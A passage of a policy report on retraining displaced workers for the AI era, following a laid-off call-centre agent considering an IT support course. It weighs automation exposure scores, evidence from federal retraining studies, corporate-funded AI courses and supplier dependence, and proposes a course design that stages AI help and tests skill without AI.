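Supporters of AI tutors can reasonably reply that cheaper teaching would free money for the rest of the programme. If a programme spends $13,000 per learner, including $5,000 on teaching, an AI tutor that cuts the teaching cost by 60% would save $3,000 per learner. For every 100 learners, that is $300,000, which could pay for three or four people to find employers and support graduates at work. If placement matters as much as Chetty and colleagues' results suggest, moving money from teaching to placement could raise earnings even if the tutor taught no better than a person.

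The saving may be smaller than that, because people often ignore a tutor unless someone schedules the work and checks on them. Relationships with employers also take years to build, even with more money. But a programme can start building them if it uses some of its money to hire three extra placement staff instead of spending it all on instructors.

A tutor could also help by making courses shorter. Graduates of the Navy's Digital Tutor outperformed sailors who had spent more than twice as long in class. If a tutor cut Denise's course from six months to three without reducing what she learned, she could start a $36,000-a-year job three months sooner and earn an extra $9,000. For displaced workers who could find other work, the time saved may be worth more than any saving on teachers.

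Better teaching might also let programmes accept more people. Reading ability made little difference to how much recruits learned from the Digital Tutor, although it mattered in the classroom. A sector programme could use a tutor to prepare applicants who narrowly fail its entry test, then admit those who catch up. It would have to check that employers were as satisfied with these graduates as with its usual ones, because losing employers' trust would harm everyone else in the programme.

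If funders spend the savings only on more course places, more people may earn certificates without any more of them starting IT jobs through the programme. For example, if a programme's contacts lead to 100 IT jobs a year and it doubles its intake from 125 to 250, its placement rate could fall from 80% to 40%, about the level for WIA vouchers.

Even good placement staff need employers with vacancies. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) accepts that retraining and job matching may not be enough to restore full employment if AI can replace people across most of the economy. If AI's reach is narrower, a programme can still choose which vacancies to train people for. The value of Denise's course depends on whether help desks keep hiring.

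## Whether the new occupation is safer from automation

Denise's course would take her from one highly exposed occupation to another. How much this should worry her depends on what exposure scores measure and whether people who retrain for less exposed work end up better off.

### How researchers score exposure

The most common score comes from Eloundou and colleagues. They had people and the AI model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task in an occupation takes. Some tasks meet this standard with the model alone, and others only if someone builds extra software around it. The second kind counts half:

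Exposure = share of tasks exposed directly + 0.5 × share exposed only with extra software

Suppose an IT support job has 20 tasks. An AI model alone could speed up six, it could speed up another eight only with extra software that hasn't been built, and it wouldn't help much with the rest. If the eight tasks that need software get half weight, the job's exposure score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. Giving them no weight would lower the score to 0.3, and full weight would raise it to 0.7. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports new ratings of 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The largest difference between its score and the older one came from this choice of weight, which no data can determine.

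A score can therefore go out of date while Denise is on her course. If companies start selling the missing software for all eight tasks, a new rating would put the job at 0.7, but the published table would still show 0.5. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) similarly warns that its own table reflects the particular AI models that rated the tasks.

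Researchers can also test AI on real work. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, complete projects from actual remote jobs. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index appeared in 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is out of date, but researchers can repeat the test on each new model.

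Anthropic has a measure that combines theoretical scores with records of how people use its AI. The measure rates about 75% of computer programmers' tasks and 70% of customer service representatives' tasks as exposed, according to eCommerceNews New Zealand. It reflects real use more closely than theoretical scores alone, but the records cover only one company's users. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that measures of this kind aren't independent evidence of how widely workers use AI, because they are partly built from the theoretical scores.

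Denise can't tell from any of these scores whether employers will cut jobs. If AI halves the time a ticket takes, a help desk might need fewer technicians, or it might answer more requests with the same number.

### What happened to exposed workers who retrained

The most encouraging evidence comes from Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), whose *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* covers 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar workers who sought help but received only job-search assistance. In the paper's latest version, trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI.

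The August 2025 version had a different emphasis. It estimated an average gain of $1,470 a quarter for exposed workers, but only about $1,040, or 29% less, for trainees who aimed at "AI-intensive" work. That term is misleading because it covered any occupation with an exposure score above the median, including office clerks and cashiers, not just people who build or use AI.

Hyman and colleagues also suggested in that version that the gains were largest in recent years because employers were short of workers and hired people they would usually have passed over. The later version emphasizes the moves into less exposed work instead. Both explanations may be partly right, since changing occupation is easier when employers are short of workers. But if the shortage caused most of the gains, Denise can't expect a similar gain when companies are hiring fewer people.

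A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about twelve times the average in randomised trials. Some of the difference may be because caseworkers decided who could enrol and chose people who seemed more determined or better prepared than their records showed. In the August version, the trainees were also more likely than their matches to have some work when they entered the programme. The researchers followed earnings for only three quarters afterwards, so they can't tell whether the gains lasted.

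In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy drew a gloomier conclusion from the same federal records. They examined more than 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than 5% included any training, and the rest involved lighter help such as job matching and career advice. Afterwards, 45% of participants returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation.

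Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine people's work was, because ordinary software mostly replaces routine tasks. About 39% of trainees moved into jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with 22% of people who had no training. They call this a slight increase, which seems to understate the difference. However, the two groups differed in many ways, so training may not explain the gap. Far more trainees, over 75%, got higher pay.

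Apprenticeships were among the most successful types of training. On an index that combines changes in pay and routine work, 71% of apprentices improved, compared with 58% of people without training. But apprentices' work became no less routine on average, so this is evidence that apprenticeships help people earn more, not that they lead to safer occupations, though apprentices' average pay score was also no higher than that of people without training. Apprentices also have an employer from the start, which removes much of the risk of ending up without a job.

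### Why both results can hold

How routine a job is differs from how exposed it is to AI. A cashier who becomes a paralegal would probably do less routine work but more work that a language model can help with. Jacobs and Canedy would count that as a move to safety, but it might be a move away from safety if judged by an exposure score. They used routineness as their measure because they were studying the years before generative AI had much effect on jobs.

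The studies also cover different people. The 45% and 27% in Jacobs and Canedy are for everyone in the system, most of whom got no training. The trainees in Hyman and colleagues' August sample had earned about $40,000 a year beforehand, partly because the researchers required earnings in every quarter they observed. Jacobs and Canedy's figures for 2023 imply that a typical trainee had earned only about $10,000. Denise, with nine years of steady work, is more like Hyman and colleagues' trainees.

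The average earnings gain can be large even if most people stay in exposed work. Suppose 40 of 100 trainees move into less exposed occupations and earn $6,000 a quarter more than their matches, while the other 60 earn $1,000 more. The average gain is $3,000, although most trainees are no safer from automation than before. Something like this may have happened, because in the August version most trainees moved to occupations at least as exposed as their old ones.

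Neither study covers enough records to settle the question. Only 22% of the training periods in Hyman and colleagues' August version had occupation codes, and Jacobs and Canedy could calculate their full index for only about 1% of their records. Leaving exposed work probably raises earnings for some trainees, but enrolling in a federal programme does not guarantee that they will leave it.

### Who would find it hardest to adapt

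Two workers equally exposed to AI can have very different prospects after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rank occupations by "adaptive capacity", which averages measures of workers' savings, how well their skills fit other growing occupations, how many jobs there are where they live, and how many of them are 55 or older.

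Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. On the adaptive capacity index, secretaries score 14 out of 100, while web and digital interface designers score 100.

In a book chapter, Manning and Aguirre put the vulnerable group at 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million. The chapter covers 300 occupations, down from 356, so the total seems to depend heavily on the data and methods. But clerical workers stand out in both versions, so they are a sensible priority for a retraining programme with limited places.

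Computer support specialists have high exposure and high adaptive capacity, which might make Denise's plan look safer than it is. The index describes the people who now do that job, and joining them wouldn't give her their savings or move her to a city with more employers. It might give her more transferable skills, but only if she learns to diagnose unfamiliar problems and not just follow one company's procedures.

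### Training to work with AI or with your hands

Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, reports that some firms in the New York area are hiring more AI-proficient workers, while others are hiring less because AI does some of the work. Firms adopting AI also mostly plan to retrain their staff rather than lay them off. That is good for people who still have a job, but it doesn't help Denise, whose employer has already let her go.

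"AI skills" can also be too vague to train for. A Miami Herald column criticises advice that workers need "AI fluency" plus qualities such as creativity and critical thinking, because it doesn't show a laid-off worker how to get a particular job. Denise would be better off learning to supervise an AI that handles support tickets, including when to reject its diagnosis. Even then, one person may be able to supervise work that used to occupy several, so learning to use AI well doesn't guarantee there will be enough jobs.

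Other people are choosing work that AI can't easily do. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes Keon Davis, who studied marketing and saw ChatGPT take over tasks from his summer internship. He became a primary-school teacher instead, partly because he thought building trust with children would be hard to automate. Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people from other careers to teach, had 30% more applications in 2026 than in 2025. The number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024.

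These figures don't show how many people changed their career plans because of AI, and Yoder notes that researchers have little information on this. Most of the people he describes are young. Denise could train as an electrician at 41, but she would have fewer years than they would to earn back the cost and might find the physical work harder.

Hands-on work can be safe from automation but pay poorly and offer little advancement. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, cites research finding that about 40% of federal trainees prepare for low-wage support roles. The most common of these, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year and offer few chances of promotion. If Denise earned $42,000 in her old job, taking one of these roles would cut her pay by more than $17,000 a year. Registered nursing pays far better but takes much longer to learn.

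A safe occupation may also become less attractive if too many displaced workers choose it. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which has low AI exposure. More applicants could hold down wages there even if AI did none of the work. Occupations with low exposure to language models may also be exposed to other technologies. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, truck driving was the most common occupation after training, at 16% of trainees, and self-driving trucks could threaten those jobs.

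Apprenticeships pay wages during training, so Denise wouldn't have to give up six months or several years of income to find out whether a new occupation suits her. But they are hard to find, since they make up only about 2% of federally funded training.

### Credentials that employers may not want

Choosing a promising occupation isn't enough if employers don't recognise the certificate. Butrymowicz (2026), in *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off*, investigated IronCircle, which ran cybersecurity boot camps under the names of American universities. One student, David Young, enrolled in the University of Central Florida's boot camp expecting a voucher worth about $400 for the CompTIA Security+ exam, which cybersecurity employers know well.

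When Young asked for the voucher, his adviser said the programme now recommended IronCircle's own new credential, which she said was aligned with CompTIA's. A CompTIA spokesman was unfamiliar with the new credential and said the course would probably not teach enough to pass CompTIA's exam. Young got his voucher after months of asking, but IronCircle closed in June 2026 and left other students without the training they had paid for.

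One bad company doesn't show that most new credentials are worthless, but few rules stop companies from adding to the more than 1.8 million that Americans can already choose from. A university's name on the certificate isn't much protection, because IronCircle's partners did little to monitor its courses. Before she enrols, Denise should look for the credential in local job advertisements and ask employers whether they have hired anyone who holds it. The same checks make sense for certificates from AI companies.

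### Is entry-level IT support a safe choice?

Official projections suggest that Denise would gain little safety by moving from customer service to IT support. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall by 4% for computer user support specialists and 5% for customer service representatives between 2024 and 2034. Both declines are modest, and both occupations will still need to replace people who leave. But the projections predate the AI agents of late 2026, so they may be too optimistic.

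Those agents can now do much of what Denise is learning. If a company gives an agent access to a faulty laptop, the agent can read the ticket, run the tests, correct the DNS setting and check that websites load. It can handle many password and software problems similarly. New technicians usually learn the job on these simple tickets, so help desks may cut entry-level hiring while keeping their experienced staff.

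How quickly AI automates IT support will depend on more than its technical ability. Employers may not want to let an AI reset passwords or change settings on every computer, and they may need a person to check its work. Old systems can also be hard to connect to it. These barriers will protect some jobs for a while, but companies have a strong reason to remove them because support tickets are frequent, similar and easy to count.

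On-site support looks safer than a remote help desk. An AI agent can't replace a cracked screen, find a loose cable behind a hospital bed or set up equipment in a classroom. Denise's experience with angry customers would also be useful when she is helping a nurse in person who can't open a patient's records. But on-site technicians also spend part of their day on software faults, and if AI handles those, an employer may need fewer technicians.

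The job doesn't have to last until Denise retires to be worth the training. Suppose IT support would pay $42,000 a year, compared with $36,000 in a job she could take now. The extra $6,000 a year would make up for the $18,000 in wages lost during the course after three years in the new job. If the job has the same chance of ending each year, and she would then go back to earning $36,000, her expected gain is:

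| Chance that the job ends each year | Expected years in the job | Extra pay | Gain after lost wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| 20% | 5 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| 33% | 3 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 2 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |

Nobody knows which row applies to IT support. A remote job that is mostly routine tickets could plausibly fall in one of the bottom two rows, and an on-site job at a hospital or school is more likely to fall in one of the top two. If Denise has no other job offer, even a short spell in IT support might be worthwhile.

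Entry-level IT support is therefore not safe from automation in general, though it could be a reasonable risk with the right employer. Before she starts the course, Denise should ask the programme how many of its recent graduates work on site, how many of last year's graduates still have their jobs, and which tickets their employers now give to AI. If the programme can't answer, she should be reluctant to give up six months of wages to take the course.

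## Dependence on the companies that supply both the automation and the tutor

Even if Denise finds a help desk that will keep hiring people, the same company may sell the chatbot that replaced her, the tutor that retrains her and the AI she uses in her next job. Several of the largest AI companies now fund retraining or run their own courses.

### Who pays for AI retraining

RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million and a goal of $1 billion. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate funding* (Allen, 2026) reports that commitments had passed $735 million by late October, with new money from Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, were already partners. RAISE US doesn't disclose individual donations, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from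 companies that sell AI.

The money also pays for support beyond courses. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), RAISE US is working with four state governments on apprenticeships, career advice and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job after a layoff. It also plans to expand training that uses AI for teaching and coaching, and promises to judge programmes by employment, earnings and advancement. Those are the right measures, but the group is too new to have results on them.

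AI companies also donate money and technology. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced in June that it would donate $200 million to help displaced workers, starting with research. Microsoft (2025) promised schools, colleges and non-profits more than $4 billion over five years. Part of that is AI and cloud technology, so the donation also brings Microsoft new users.

Some of these sums are small for the number of people they are meant to reach. OpenAI is giving £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help train up to 25,000 young people, with priority for those out of work. If all the places fill, that is £40 each, which would buy only a brief introduction. The charity plans a wider programme, so £40 may not be the full cost.

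### What the courses teach and what the companies report

OpenAI (2025) aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Its free Academy offers 14 online courses, which last between 30 minutes and three hours each and about 19 hours in total. OpenAI lists one of its own products as the focus of each of 13 courses, and the other teaches managers to plan AI adoption.

The courses teach people to write clear requests, check an AI's output, hand work to agents and build software with OpenAI's models. These skills are useful to someone who already has an occupation, but none of the courses would teach Denise to find a network fault.

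To earn a badge, a learner has to score 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions, which the software draws from a bank of 50. Learners who fail can try again with a new selection, but if both tests had 20 questions, about eight in the second would be repeats. The badge is therefore weak evidence of skill, and OpenAI cautions that it isn't a certification.

Google's AI Professional Certificate consists of seven short courses and a project, in which learners use Google products such as Gemini and NotebookLM. Coursera, which hosts it, describes the content as "universal, transferable capabilities". Some laid-off workers take it through a reskilling fund that the telecoms company Verizon offers to former employees. *Expanding the Google AI Professional Certificate with vibe coding* (Gevelber, 2026) reports on the certificate's popularity but not on how many of those former employees found work.

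Google's older Career Certificates are closer to what Denise needs, since they prepare people for fields such as IT support and cybersecurity. Over 70% of American graduates reported a new job, a promotion or a raise (Gevelber, 2025, *Unlocking opportunity together with the Google Career Certificates*). The survey had no comparison group, and graduates with good news may have been more likely to answer. The figure also includes raises for people who never lost a job, so a state can't use it to estimate what the certificate would do for laid-off call agents. Some critics question the certificates' value in the job market, according to Work Shift.

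Most of the other published numbers measure reach. Microsoft's certificates on Coursera have had more than 1.3 million enrolments. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports that more than 4 million people have engaged with the Academy's content, but its summary gives the figure as "4 million engagements", which could count the same person several times. None of these figures measures what people can do without the product.

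### When the product changes or disappears

A learner who depends on one product can lose access to it if the price rises. *Practical AI skills for everyone* (Gevelber, 2026) explains that people who take Google's AI certificate get three free months of Google AI Pro, a paid service. If Denise's six-month course relied on a similar offer, she would have to start paying halfway through, while she had no wage, or switch to a weaker free version.

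The product may also change while she is learning it. Google added a course on building apps with AI less than six months after it launched the certificate. OpenAI (2026) plans to keep updating its courses as its products change. Updated lessons are better than obsolete ones, but someone who finishes in March may find by September that newer applicants have a fuller version of the same certificate.

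Colleges and job centres have little control over the courses OpenAI supplies. They can't yet export them to their own teaching systems, although OpenAI is working on a way to do so. If OpenAI withdrew a course, a college that had built its timetable around it would have no copy to teach from.

Users have already lost access to AI tools suddenly. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. In 2024 AllHere, the start-up behind a chatbot for Los Angeles schools, furloughed most of its staff about three months after the chatbot's launch, and the school district switched the chatbot off. IronCircle's closure probably did more harm to individuals, because its boot-camp students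 had already paid.

It is harder to say how much such losses reduce what people can do. People did worse in the experiments where a chat assistant was taken away without warning, but they had nothing to switch to. During a real outage, Denise could open a rival chatbot within minutes, unless her employer allowed only one.

### How often the AI has to be available

Suppose a help desk is choosing between two technicians. Worker A resolves 70 tickets a week alone and 90 with AI. Worker B resolves 40 alone and 95 with AI. If the AI is available for a share p of their work, their average outputs are:

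Worker A = 70 + 20p

Worker B = 40 + 55p

The two are equal when 30 = 35p, so B resolves more tickets only if the AI is available more than about 86% of the time.

| AI available | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 95 |
| 95% | 89 | 92 |
| 86% | 87 | 87 |
| 80% | 86 | 84 |
| 50% | 80 | 68 |

A commercial AI service that was down 14% of the time would soon lose its customers, so outages alone are a poor reason to prefer A. But the AI may also be unable to help when the service is running. Security rules may keep it off certain machines, or a customer's network may be down. Network failures are a common reason for calling IT support, and they can also cut off access to an online assistant.

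Wrong answers can be worse than no answers. If the AI is always available but misdiagnoses some tickets, A notices the errors and works at the unaided rate of 70 on those tickets, while B follows the bad advice and works at a rate of 20. B then outperforms A only if the AI is right on more than about 91% of tickets.

Averages also don't show how much output a team loses when the AI fails. If it fails for a whole day, a team of people like A loses 22% of its usual output and a team of people like B loses 58%. A hospital that needs its computers fixed the same day might reasonably choose A, even if B resolves more tickets over the year.

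### Why higher output may not mean higher pay

With a reliable AI, B does more work than A, but an employer won't necessarily pay B more, because the amount it is willing to pay depends on how much output it would lose without the worker.

Suppose the AI could resolve 85 tickets a week on its own, and that resolving one ticket every week for a year is worth $600 to the employer.

| Annual value to the employer | Worker A | Worker B |
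|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | $42,000 | $24,000 |
| Worker with AI | $54,000 | $57,000 |
| AI without a worker | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| What the worker adds to the AI | $3,000 | $6,000 |

Before the AI arrived, an employer could afford to pay A up to $42,000. Now neither worker adds enough to justify a salary. Even if the AI is available only 95% of the time, B adds less than $7,000 a year and A about $5,000. Being able to work without the AI would protect A if A lost access to a product, but it offers little protection against an AI that can do nearly the whole job.

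The result changes if the work needs a person, for example to replace a cracked screen or take responsibility for resetting a surgeon's password. The AI alone may then produce almost nothing, and both workers are valuable. But B's wage may still be low if almost anyone could reach 95 tickets with the same AI, because the employer can hire whoever will accept the least. A is harder to replace because fewer people can do what A does when the AI fails.

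B's dependence also strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. The AI raises the value of B's output by $33,000 and the value of A's by only $12,000, so an employer with a team of Bs would pay far more to keep it than one with a team of As. Competition should keep the price well below the most the employer would pay. But if the employer has built its help desk's procedures around one company's product and hired people who can't work without it, that company could raise its price considerably before the employer switched, and some of the increase might come out of wages.

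### What a company's certificate is worth

In *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) tested whether displaying an online certificate helps people find work. Their experiment covered about 880,000 Coursera learners who had just completed courses in business, IT, data science or computer science, and who either lived in developing countries or had no college degree. Half, chosen at random, got reminders to add their certificate to LinkedIn and an easier way to do it.

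Among the roughly 40,000 people whose LinkedIn profiles the researchers could check, 17% of the comparison group reported a new job within about a year. Reminders to display a certificate raised that by one percentage point, which is a good result for a couple of notifications. But everyone in the experiment had already earned a certificate, so it tested the value of displaying one rather than the value of the training.

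The reminders led only about 3 in 100 people to share a certificate they wouldn't otherwise have shared. Athey and Palikot estimate that, if sharing explains the whole effect of the reminders, it raised those people's chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to almost 50. Only about 1% of the certificates came from longer professional programmes like Google's, so the experiment can't show whether those certificates are worth more.

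A certificate also loses value if employers can't tell what it means. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that people who completed a course called AI Foundations would earn a certification of "job-ready AI skills". Its Academy now has a course of the same name that leads only to a badge. An employer who sees "AI Foundations" on Denise's CV might not know whether she earned the certification or the badge. OpenAI's certification app is open only to organisations and educational institutions it has invited, so she couldn't sign up on her own while she was unemployed.

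OpenAI also plans a jobs platform, which could help a lot because most ordinary retraining lacks contact with employers. But one company would then teach applicants, certify them and help decide which employers see them. Employers might have more trouble finding people on the platform who had learned the same skills elsewhere, and an OpenAI certificate could become much less useful if the platform closed.

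### Company money and research in public policy

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, wants states to test ideas that Congress can later adopt. The group is also exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage employers to keep people working, according to Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*. The companies that fund the group are large employers, and its members help design the pilots, so some of them could collect incentives they helped design.

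The Decoder questions the group's independence because its technology backers stand to gain most from the spread of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public as anger about AI grew. Both companies therefore have reasons to want a visible response to job losses, whether or not it works.

As a sensible safeguard, RAISE US's Policy Lab will take no corporate contributions. The lab could still study pilots partly funded by companies, and it isn't clear whether a gift from the OpenAI Foundation counts as corporate. The group's advisers include the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Raj Chetty and Sal Khan, whose work supplies some of the best evidence on displacement, training and AI tutors. Their advisory role is a reason to have someone else evaluate the pilots, though it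 doesn't discredit their research.

Governments may also come to depend on AI companies for information about which jobs will last. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations by whether AI is likely to automate, reorganise or expand them, or barely affect them, and offers the result to guide policy. It rightly distinguishes what AI can do from whether a job will disappear, because customers may want a person and lower prices may raise demand. But these judgements could easily be wrong, and a company that sells automation has a reason to prefer the milder forecast. If a government relied on such a classification and it overestimated demand for help-desk workers, thousands of people could train for jobs that never appear.

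Anthropic (2026) acknowledges part of this problem in its economic policy framework. The company accepts that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story" and calls for rules requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their products and how this affects workers. A critic quoted by Fortune goes further and argues that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. That seems right, since a government that relies on voluntary reports can't make a company publish embarrassing figures.

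Anthropic helps to fund RAISE US, but it also published the review that found retraining would barely reduce high unemployment. This is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus model extracted data from the studies, but other researchers can check the results against the original trials, which they can't do with a company's private usage records.

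The review's scepticism about retraining isn't entirely against Anthropic's interests, because if retraining doesn't work, governments may have to pay for more income support instead. But Anthropic also supports, in its framework, government rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reaches about 10%, as long as they apply to every company, and such rules could reduce its sales. Their main weakness is that they would take effect after many people had already lost their jobs.

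### Should a retraining programme use these companies?

There is a good case for accepting the companies' help. Workers have always relied on tools made by someone else, and IT technicians have long built careers on Microsoft's software or Cisco's network equipment. Much of what Denise learns with one chatbot, such as describing a fault precisely and checking the answer before acting on it, should also work with another. If a programme's staff worry that a company will withdraw its model, they could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't change or remove a copy the programme already has, though the programme would need someone to maintain it.

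The companies can also afford to build something like the Navy's Digital Tutor, which is far beyond most training budgets, including a local college's. Google also has a group of more than 150 employers that hire its certificate graduates or use its courses to train their staff.

An AI company earns money when people keep using its product, whether or not they could manage without it. OpenAI describes learning as "part of deployment", which is reasonable for a company that wants customers to use its software well. It also has a reason to teach well, since graduates who can't do their jobs would damage its reputation. But it has little reason to test them with its product switched off, and even less to publish a poor result.

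The skills may also lose value as the product improves. Denise might spend weeks learning to break a fault into small steps because the current AI handles long problems poorly, and the next version may not need her to do this. Her knowledge of how networks fail should last longer, and she can use it with any company's AI. A company's course could therefore be a useful addition to her training in IT support, but it would be a poor substitute for it.

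## How to design and test a programme for lasting skill

A programme could base Denise's six months on the evidence, although some of it is much stronger than the rest. The timetable below is one possibility, and its exact weeks are guesses because most experiments tested single elements, not whole courses.

| Weeks | With AI | Without AI | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Her own attempt, then hints, then a worked example | One short session a week | Two classes a week |
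| 7–16 | Fewer hints, with feedback after each ticket | Two sessions a week that mix old and new faults | One class and one call with a coach each week |
| 17–22 | Half her tickets with a second company's AI | Three sessions a week, then the exam | Practice interviews and visits to employers |
| 23–26 | The employer's own AI | Faults the AI can't reach | A placement on a help desk |

### Practising with less and less help

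The tutor stays locked on each ticket until Denise writes down which fault she suspects and what she would test first. The evidence for trying before getting help is moderately strong. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* combined 53 studies and found an average effect size of 0.36 in favour of students tackling problems before instruction rather than after it.

Two small experiments with AI are less encouraging. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had 105 university students answer questions about short texts and then tested them without AI. Students who had a chatbot throughout practice averaged 4.03 correct answers out of 8. Those who had to wait for an algorithm to give them access averaged 5.11, and those who never had a chatbot averaged 5.25. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), 55 data-science students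 averaged 4.75 out of 10 with immediate AI help, 5.67 with delayed help and 5.70 with none.

Delaying the AI seems to avoid harm, but neither experiment shows that it works better than having no AI. People in Rotter's delayed group made only about 2.5 requests each, compared with 11 for those with constant access, so they came close to practising without AI.

A timer would be a poor way to decide when an AI tutor gives a learner more help. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had adults write essays with a chatbot that at first gave guidance but wouldn't draft text. Some people unlocked drafting by stating a position and supporting it, while others got it after a set time. Of the 60 people whose timer ran out before they submitted, 38 hadn't yet made a supported argument, and 16 hadn't written anything.

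*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that late access to a chatbot worked best when people had enough time, but people under time pressure wrote better essays if they had it from the start. Denise's early practice tickets should therefore have generous deadlines, even though real tickets often won't.

After a worker attempts a task, the AI tutor gives her hints before answers. The evidence that this prevents harm is fairly good, because it includes the large Turkish trial, but there is less evidence that it builds extra skill. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got earlier access to AI help with mathematical proofs scored higher on homework, but had no clear advantage on an exam without AI.

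The evidence for gradually withdrawing help is weaker, since much of it comes from experiments on simple movements. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) notes that it is hard to judge when to withdraw an AI's support without holding the learner back. A programme could start with a simple rule: it removes one level of hint after Denise solves two tickets of the same kind alone, and restores it if she then fails two.

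It could also track what *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) calls "solo share", the fraction of someone's time on a problem that passes before they ask the AI for help. If Denise's solo share on DNS tickets drops from 60% to 20%, her instructor should find out why.

Spaced practice without AI has the strongest support of any teaching method in this course. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, spacing helps even when total study time stays the same. But people have to recall something in each session. In *Spaced education in medical residents*, researchers emailed trainee doctors short reminders of key facts, and the reminders didn't improve quiz results overall. First-year doctors made 17% fewer errors on the facts they had seen again, though this could be chance, since they were only one subgroup. Denise should diagnose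 an old fault from memory rather than reread how she fixed it.

The evidence for having trainees practise with a second AI system is only indirect and comes from experiments in which varied practice helped people solve unfamiliar problems. But this practice costs little, and it shows whether a trainee has learned the work or only how to use one product.

### Exams, people and employers

The main purpose of the supervised exam without AI is to measure skill. There is strong evidence that a programme needs supervision, since about a quarter of the people in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI after being told not to. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) recommends keeping AI out of the first hard attempt and the final check, and allowing it freely for realistic work once learners have shown they can manage alone. That order makes sense for Denise, although the framework as a whole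 is untested.

There is good evidence that scheduled human contact helps people find work, and weaker evidence that it helps them learn. Mathematica's *What Works to Help Job Seekers?* reports that individual help from staff was cost-effective in the national experiment on federal job training. The contact should involve Denise's work, because tutors who mainly offered encouragement barely raised children's use of an AI reading platform. Each week, her instructor could go through three of her recent tickets with her and ask why she ran each test.

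Placement with an employer is part of the programmes with the largest proven earnings gains, but those trials tested placement together with screening and coaching. Placement also takes the longest to arrange. *Expanding the Scale and Reach of Per Scholas in a Post-COVID Environment*, from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), reports more than 850 employer partners. A new programme might have ten, so it should find out how many people those employers will take before deciding how many learners to admit.

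Software for parts of this course already exists. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (Kadir, 2026) describes a system for adult workplace learning that saves and locks the learner's first answer before any coaching, then withdraws the coach for a new task. The system passed all 3,990 checks in 120 scripted runs, but the learners were invented, so the runs don't show that anyone learned more. Kadir also acknowledges that the system can't stop a learner from getting help elsewhere.

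### Testing work with AI and work without it

Many help desks will expect Denise to use AI, so an exam without it may seem as pointless as making an accountant work without a spreadsheet. This objection is partly right. If AI reliably writes polite replies to customers, there is little reason to fail her for being slow to write them without AI.

But working with AI includes noticing when it is wrong, and people are often bad at this. Su and colleagues asked participants, nearly all of whom had degrees, to check AI-written passages against sources without AI help. The participants caught only 49% of the flawed passages (779 of 1,592). Those who had unlocked drafting through their own writing checked faster than those who had waited for a timer, but were about equally accurate.

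Denise should therefore take two tests. In the first, she handles 20 tickets with an AI that gives the wrong diagnosis on six of them. The examiner counts both the errors she catches and the correct diagnoses she rejects, because someone who rejected every diagnosis would catch all six errors but be useless on a help desk.

Six errors in 20 is probably far more than she would see at work, but at a realistic rate, such as 2%, a set of 20 would usually contain no errors for her to catch. She may also look harder for errors because she expects them. The instructor can reduce this effect by including a few wrong diagnoses in ordinary practice without warning her.

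In the second test, she diagnoses faults on real machines with no AI. The test should cover only the parts of the job where she might have to overrule the AI or work during a network failure.

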